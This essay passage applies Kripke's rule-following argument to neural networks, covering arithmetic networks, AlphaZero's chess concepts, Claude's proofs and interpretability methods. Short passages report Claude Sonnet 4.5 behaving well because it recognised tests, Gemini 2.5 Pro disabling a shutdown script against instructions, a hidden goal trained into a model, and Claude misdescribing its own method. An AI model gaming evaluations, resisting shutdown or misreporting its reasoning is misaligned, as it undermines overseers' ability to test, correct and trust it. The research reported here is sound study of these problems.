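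Checking every pair does not tell us what would make an answer a mistake. Suppose a memory chip fails and the network starts to answer 18 to 60 + 70. We would say that it had gone wrong. In a 1984 lecture, Kripke argued that nothing about a machine considered by itself could make this true. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument from a transcript. Applied to addition, it goes roughly like this:

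1. Every physical machine has a limited capacity, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so what it actually does never matches addition for all numbers.
2. We therefore want to say that it adds because it would give the right sums if it did not malfunction.
3. But a machine malfunctions only in relation to a program it is supposed to be running. The same output can be a fault in a machine for adding and correct in a machine for something else.
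4. Nothing physical in the machine shows which program it is supposed to be running. We usually know this from the intentions of whoever designed it.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, notes that a machine with a melted component could still be correctly running some eccentric program. One of his readers pointed out that fuses are designed to blow.

Kripke was attacking functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, as the states of a program are. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) presents this argument as a consequence of Kripke's case against explaining meaning by dispositions. If the argument against functionalism works, it applies to a brain as much as to a network, because no human designed the brain. So it gives us no special reason to think that networks are beyond our understanding.

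### Replies from mechanism, training and function

Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could open a calculator, even one from another planet, and see whether it was adding or quadding. Nanda and colleagues did much the same with their network. A network that treated some pairs as exceptions would need something inside it to identify them, and its answers for those pairs would probably have changed when the team removed everything except the five frequencies.

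Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes conforming to a rule from having an internal structure that the rule describes and that causes the behaviour. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. We have to look inside to find out which rule describes its workings. The small adding network does have an internal structure that its rule describes. But by inspecting a machine we can learn only what it does and what it will do next. We could learn that the chip had failed and that the answer would now be 18, and Kripke could still ask why this is a broken adding machine and not a working machine of another kind.

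Training might provide the missing standard: 18 would be a mistake because training penalised answers like it, even before the chip failed. But training covered only about 3,800 pairs. A function that agreed with addition on those and differed on the other 8,900 or so would have done just as well in training. We can say that the programmers would have marked the other pairs by the same rule, but then we are relying on their intentions again. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise a similar difficulty for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. A model's training objective may support predictions about new cases, but a sceptic can ask why we should assume that those cases will resemble the old ones.

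Another reply appeals to function. Many philosophers of biology hold that pumping blood is the heart's function because hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive. Burgess says that evolution explains only what the heart does and doesn't give it a purpose. According to Feser, Buechner objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have been equally good for survival.

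The reply from function works better for the network than for the brain, because we know much more about the network's history. Training strengthened the five waves because they reduced the loss. We can therefore reasonably say that the waves are for producing correct sums, and that the neurons carrying them malfunction if a bad chip silences them. Training also penalised large weights, and exceptions to addition would probably have needed extra weight, so addition was in a definite sense the simpler function for this network to learn. Lewis had claimed that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, and Burgess could only respond to this sort of metaphysics with an "incredulous stare". The sum of a network's squared weights is much less mysterious than naturalness. It explains why the network came to add, but someone who shares Kripke's worry will say that it does not show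 that the network ought to add.

Some philosophers think Kripke's argument fails at an earlier step. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual definition of physical computation, arguing that it avoids his criticisms and need not be circular.

The simplest explanation may be that 18 is a mistake because people built the network to add and would correct it or stop using it if it gave that answer. This accepts premise 2 of the shared-practice argument, that practices fix meanings. But the practice here is human arithmetic, in which the researchers take part. We can therefore grasp whatever meaning that practice gives the network's outputs, and we aren't missing any further meaning if the outputs have none of their own.

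### Numbers longer than those in training

Ordinary addition has no largest number, so nobody can check every case. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues reported training six fairly small language models on sums up to a certain length and testing them on longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
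|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

The first two models never learned to add well, so we can infer little from their failure on longer sums. The other four are more interesting, especially Llama-3.2-1B and Lucie-7B, which were nearly perfect until the numbers were a digit or two longer than those in training. When Barman and colleagues gave the models a special way of representing numbers, accuracy one or two digits beyond the training range rose to between 27% and 73%, but three or four digits beyond, it was still about 10% at best.

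They see this as the kind of collapse the quus problem would lead one to expect. The comparison is only partly right. Kripke's sceptical argument applies equally to a model that never makes a mistake, since its record would still be finite. A model that gets longer sums wrong may also have no settled way of continuing, rather than following a different rule as the pupil who wrote 1004 seemed to.

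Part of the difficulty also seems to be keeping track of which digits line up, rather than adding them. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about the position of each digit, but nothing about carrying, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits beyond the training range rose from 0% to 34%. They accept that their test does not fully separate representing long numbers from adding them.

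In another experiment, larger models received a step-by-step rule for adding and had to write out each step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with correct steps. As with Claude's account of 36 + 59, a right answer was poor evidence that the model had followed the procedure it was supposed to use.

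The models named here were released between 2019 and 2025, and the largest has about 70 billion weights. The results do not cover the leading commercial models of 2026 or models that can use a calculator or run code. For the small models that learned to add, the description "it adds" predicts their answers well only for numbers up to the lengths they trained on. People who add long numbers by hand also make mistakes, but their accuracy does not usually collapse when a sum is one digit longer than any in their school textbook.

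## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who studied them

The researchers who explained how small networks add already understood the mathematics they found inside the networks. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder case because it plays chess better than any human, so it may use ideas that no human player has had. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself.

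People share almost nothing with AlphaZero except chess, but both play by the same rules. Premise 4 of the shared-practice argument, that humans do not share the agent's practices, is therefore false here, at least for what happens on the board. The case shows how far one shared practice can take us towards understanding a mind with a very different history.

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, then picks a move. Training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favours and the results of the games.

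### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Researchers first looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people already had. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They looked for simple concepts, such as still having both bishops, and more complicated ones that programmers had written into Stockfish, another chess program. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the network's activations how far the concept applies to a position.

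The probes generally did badly on the untrained network. For many concepts, they improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, so AlphaZero had learned to encode many of the distinctions that human players draw. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

The match with human concepts was not perfect. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of material, the value of the pieces each side has left, became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting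 towards "alien representations". That is possible, but a network might also just drop information that is no longer useful once it has nearly selected a move.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was expected to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late.

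In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had considered and rated lower. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they wrote as a list of weights, v. If a concept explains why AlphaZero preferred a line, it should be more strongly present there than in the inferior line:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

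Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the inferior line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 2) in the preferred line, and (2, 1, 4) and then (3, 2, 2) in the inferior one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the preferred line scores of 5 and 4, and the inferior line scores of 1 and 2, so these weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of. The real layers had up to 16,384 activations, and the method favoured solutions in which most of the weights were zero. For plans to avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.

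This produced many candidates, some of them useless or already familiar to chess players. To find the useful ones, the team tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

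To check whether the remaining concepts were new, the team fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network. AlphaZero's games produced a somewhat greater variety of activations in two late layers. The team kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because the filter compares concepts with the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them, it could keep an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get the chance to play.

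### Four grandmasters and their scores

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to find the best continuation in about four puzzles per concept, then studied the lines AlphaZero preferred in the same positions, and finally attempted four new puzzles per concept. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

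| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more exposed square, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around Black's king. Some moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally counted as nine points for six, and keep developing the other pieces. White stands better in that position only because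 the pawn has moved, and would be lost if it were still on its old square. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's plan useful but part of it "not natural". That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones later.

The scores are encouraging, but the study was very small and had no control group. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, but acknowledge that the later ones may still have been easier. They also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. The experiment with the student network had dealt with this problem by also training the student on random positions for comparison. A second group of grandmasters could likewise have studied AlphaZero's lines in random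 positions, though few players of that strength are available to recruit.

It is also hard to say what the players learned. Four positions fit more than one concept, just as the numbers up to 1000 fit more than one rule. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what their examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. The grandmasters may be like Ginsborg's child, who knows that 42 comes after 40 but cannot state the rule. That would still be an achievement, because they could go on correctly in new positions, at least more often than before.

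More contact with AlphaZero might help the grandmasters understand its concepts. They had limited time and only a fixed set of its lines to study, whereas Evans-Pritchard learned to use the oracle among people who could correct him. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which would show them why their own plans fail as well as what AlphaZero would have done.

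Someone might object that AlphaZero does not really play chess, since it has no wish to win and feels nothing when it loses. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and have weaknesses to exploit. So a grandmaster may choose a move for a good reason that AlphaZero would never have. This difference is less of a problem for a human trying to understand AlphaZero, because its moves depend on the position and a human player can see what is good about them.

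### New words for machine concepts

The puzzles let Schut's team teach concepts they had no names for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for such concepts. Chess players developed words like "fork", which means one piece attacking two others at once, by playing and discussing games together. If AlphaZero has concepts of its own, Hewitt's team expects that we will have to develop words for them too.

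A new word can also stop people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers at OpenAI called part of a network a "sentiment neuron" because it responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" concedes that we may already be able to describe any concept if we use enough words, but asks us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that we can't understand AI without them.

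They also proposed a way to add words to a language model. Researchers put a new token into requests such as "Give me a … answer", then adjust only the numbers that represent this token until the model produces the kind of answer they want. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Its guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. A new word trained to mean something like "different from your last answer" made the guesses much more varied.

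That word conveyed a human concept to a model. Another was meant to convey a model's concept to humans, and stood for whatever Gemma rated as a good answer. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is small, but the answers revealed something about Gemma's standards. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

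A model can sometimes explain a word it has learned this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven words and asked a newer Gemma model what they meant. For a word that produced wrong answers, its explanation included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on a description of the word. The team tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the new word and measuring how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its usual answers (0%) towards the training examples (100%).

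| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description in English | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the descriptions worked well, but Gemma did not write them alone. A stronger model, Gemini, summarised Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Gemini may sometimes have drawn on how Gemma behaved in those answers rather than on what Gemma wrote about the word.

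Gemma's synonyms were odder. It suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the team asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini's median fell from 37 to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, though a person asked for a lack answer might also guess that something should be missing from it.

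People had chosen all seven concepts beforehand, so in these experiments a model explained words whose meaning the researchers already knew. The grandmasters had the harder task of learning a concept that nobody could explain to them. An experiment could combine the two by training a word on one of AlphaZero's concepts and testing whether a model's explanation of it helps a chess player.

### Proofs that a model found

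Mathematicians already have a common language for ideas that a machine finds, because a proof must set out its argument in terms that others can check. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The paper is five pages long, which Antipov (2026) highlights in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research").

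The problem concerns operators, which move the points of a space in a regular way. Spinning a globe, for example, moves most points but leaves the line through the poles in place. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only the origin. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

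Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside check by Go Check Yourself, reports that three different proof checkers accepted the Lean version. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. A checker would also accept a correct proof of an easier theorem, and mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces.

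People can understand Claude's proof mainly because they share the practice of mathematics with Claude. Claude learned mathematics largely from what people had written, and its proof uses definitions and inferences as mathematicians do. A reader who doubts a step can examine it and, if it were wrong, could show others why. A reader who follows the whole proof understands why the theorem is true.

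Claude may have had other reasons for trying this construction. The difference is clearest with a counterexample, which someone can check without knowing how anyone thought of it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. To check such a counterexample, one can calculate that it meets the conjecture's condition and that it sends two different points to the same place.

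Anthropic has published Claude's account of how it reached a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function. Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions, about as much text as a couple of hundred novels. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the work to understand the result and how it related to earlier research. In its commentary, Anthropic describes the "courage" to treat an entire space at once as, in a sense, the decisive step. This description helps other mathematicians see which idea to take from the proof, but it is weaker evidence about what happened inside the model. Claude's account may be accurate, but when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school instead of the one it had used.

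Human proofs also leave out much of how they were found. People can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without knowing how anyone first thought of it, and few would say that following it means they understand Euclid's mind. A test like the grandmasters' could check whether mathematicians understand how Claude works on a problem. They would study several of its proofs and then predict which approach it would try on a new problem. A mathematician could do badly at this and still have understood every line of the proofs.

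## Reading the internal states of a language model

Researchers can learn little from Claude's proofs about what went on inside Claude as it produced them, so they have to study its activations. Nanda and colleagues could do this for their small network that did addition because it had one task and they knew the right answers. A language model does many things, and nobody has a list of what its activations might stand for.

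### Finding features

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. Researchers first tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

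A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pull these patterns apart. It works roughly like this:

1. It takes in the list of activations for one token, x.
2. It computes a much longer list, f, with one number for each candidate feature. None of these numbers is negative.
3. It tries to rebuild x by multiplying each feature's number by a fixed pattern and adding up the results: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …
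4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part of the last formula is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most of the numbers in f to zero. The patterns all have the same length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers and the autoencoder had three patterns: (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for the colour red. The activations (1.2, 1.6) could then be 1.2 of bridges plus 1.6 of France, or simply 2 of red. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours red, which is wrong if the text was about a bridge in France. The method assumes that only a few features are active at any moment, which may not be true of the network.

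*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the best-known result, from 2024, in which Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at once. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Other bridges could activate the feature too. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own features, so the autoencoder probably did not capture all of the model's concepts.

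### Tracing how features produce an answer

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

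The team first trained a set of features to stand in for the model's neurons. They then calculated how much each feature active on this sentence contributed to later features and to the final word. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed directly to "Austin", but more weakly.

Because the features only stand in for the real neurons, the team tested the account on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they added features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain these answers, so the model seems to have used Texas as an intermediate step. However, tracing gave the team satisfying results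 for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried.

Another way to find such steps is the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes to the activations at one layer affect what the model goes on to write. By averaging these estimates over many positions in many texts, researchers can turn the activations at a middle layer into a list of words. Some positions give very noisy estimates that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by sorting the activations into clusters, making a separate estimate for each cluster and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

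Changing activations can also show why a model behaves well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, which was unexpectedly good. But it had also become better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

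Anthropic's researchers responded by using a steering vector, a direction in the activations that goes with some concept or behaviour. A common way to find one is to average the activations over two sets of texts and take the difference. For awareness of being in a test, this would be

v = (average when the situation looks like a test) − (average when it looks real).

Researchers can then replace the model's activations x with x − αv while it is running, where α sets the strength of the change. When Anthropic's team subtracted their vector, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

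The team subtracted the vector for a suspected reason for behaving well, and the model behaved worse. The suspected reason was probably part of the explanation, but subtracting a vector can affect more than the concept it is named for. If the subtraction also made the model less cautious in general, misbehaviour might have risen for that reason. Researchers can check by subtracting other vectors of the same size, including one for caution.

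### Telling a goal from a belief

Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that are directed at something that can be true or false. If researchers know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, they can't tell whether the model is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if they know the complete proposition, such as that a certain group of people is often denied loans, they can't tell whether the system believes that this happens or has it as a goal.

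Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, the log records that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would link each attitude to the earlier ones that were reasons for it, and to the mechanism that produced it. It could not include every attitude, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and endless similar things. The log might therefore record only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. Some entries might need new notation if neither we nor the system had words for them.

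Researchers know nearly as much about a neural network as Lewis's interpreter knew about Karl, but they still need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers discusses two main kinds of principle. On causal principles, a state represents cats if cats normally cause it, while on use-based principles, it represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. He notes that causal principles seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use-based principles often leave several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two.

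In a 2022 experiment, researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer changed, then restored the original values in one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. A middle layer was especially important. When they adjusted that layer, the model wrote that the tower was in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally connect the two in either direction, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

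The causes of an internal state can give a quite different impression of it than its effects do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model answer "John" to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the causes would find passwords and Gospels and might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

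What an internal state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is a different substance. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid. If the same holds for AI systems, two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different substances, and examining their internal states would not reveal the difference. Wittgenstein suggested a similar limit when he remarked that God could not have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of.

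Chalmers suggests either including the surroundings in the evidence or using only the part of the content that depends on internal states alone, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second is often enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a model plans to contaminate that liquid does not need to determine which planet's word the model is using.

Some philosophers would object that a language model has no mind and so no beliefs or goals to log. Chalmers replies that we can use a less demanding notion of these states. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its target, and such states can help explain what a system does. With this notion, thought logging can proceed before anyone settles whether models have minds. A defender of the shared-practice argument can still object that a thermostat's target is not the kind of meaning the argument is about.

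No existing method comes close to producing a complete log. Autoencoders mainly find concepts, although some of their features may correspond to whole propositions. One research team has combined detectors for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country, and can read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. It is less clear how to extend such methods to goals. A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, so it can't be relied on as a complete log either.

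### Human words for a network's features

Because there are millions of features, researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggests a short description in English. In the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude labelled its own features and rated just under half of them interpretable.

The labeller is in much the same position as Quine's linguist when she writes down "Rabbit". Texts that activate a feature may fit "the Golden Gate Bridge", "famous sights in San Francisco" and "large suspension bridges" about equally well. To choose a label, the labeller has to assume that the feature stands for one thing and that people have words for it. This is a form of the principle of charity, and it carries the risk Gellner saw in anthropology of finding sense where there is none.

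In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. The features the autoencoders found scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. A pattern that appears whenever the input contains the word "bridge" will look like a feature for bridges, even though the network does nothing sensible with it. A convincing label for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the concept.

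Interventions test feature labels more strictly. A random network produces only gibberish, so amplifying one of its features cannot make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a trained model's representation of Texas with that of California, they could use their labels to predict a particular new answer, and the prediction could have failed. A charitable interpretation of a feature is then only a hypothesis, which researchers can keep or reject based on the experiment.

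Interventions can also help researchers choose between some rival labels for features. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" doesn't show whether the first set of features stands for Texas or for the place whose capital is Austin. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city. If the model changed its answer from Houston to Los Angeles, "Texas" would be the better label. Some features respond to a topic but have little effect on the output. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

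Even so, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical functions, such as one that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They first looked for a part of the network that reproduced its behaviour, then tried to work out what that part computed. Different parts could reproduce the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. They also tried starting with a possible algorithm and looking for it in the network. Incompatible algorithms could match the network's internal states, even when the researchers changed those states.

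This is more serious than the disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza, which may be two versions of one algorithm. But it is less sweeping than Quine's claim, because it concerns the tests that researchers now use, and stricter tests might eliminate some of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who mainly want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. People do need one if they want to know what the network is really computing. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so it is unclear how many rival explanations a traced answer such as "Austin" would have.

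### What the laboratories now hope to explain

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed researchers who wanted to use them for practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. The team expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary detector, but reports that it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things, and they were no better than a plain steering vector at reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap about the field, notes that autoencoders did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and steering models.

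The DeepMind team still consider autoencoders good at finding things nobody was looking for. Autoencoders have revealed, for example, that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing mentioned in its input. Other researchers used them to find a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. But the team think it is usually better to collect examples and study a question directly when researchers can already state it.

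In December 2025, the team announced that they had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works. They now choose a practical problem, find a task that measures progress on it and try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Instead of examining its activations, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this by telling it that shutting down had absolute priority, and it then always complied.

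*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who judge their work by practical results will keep whatever improves the results, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model. The objection has some force, because a steering vector can reliably change a model's behaviour while nobody knows how it does so. But the poor results also gave researchers reason to doubt their explanations, since a feature that really captured a concept should have helped to detect it in unfamiliar text.

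In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argues that neurons only seemed tangled because of poor tools and faults in the design of early networks. This supports the case for understanding networks in detail. Cammarata had earlier helped to make the case against it by working on some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99–100% were in a version with an improved design and the same size and training data.

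Cammarata's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B count the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these directions have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

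Researchers also rely on charity when they interpret neurons. With a little ingenuity, a person can connect almost any two things, and Cammarata says that the exact percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". It helps that researchers can watch a neuron develop during training, so they do not have to invent the connection afterwards.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, put such descriptions to stricter tests. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and asked what could be done with a description alone:

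| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Another model predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy when the alternative is random text |
| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations, token by token | The simulation repairs 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| A model writes text meant to activate the neuron | The text activates it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

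The first test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American geography" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text. Simulating a neuron is harder, because it means using the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond. These results are good evidence that many descriptions are more than plausible stories. The results apply mainly to a neuron's strongest activations, but those seem to matter most. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from certain layers, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

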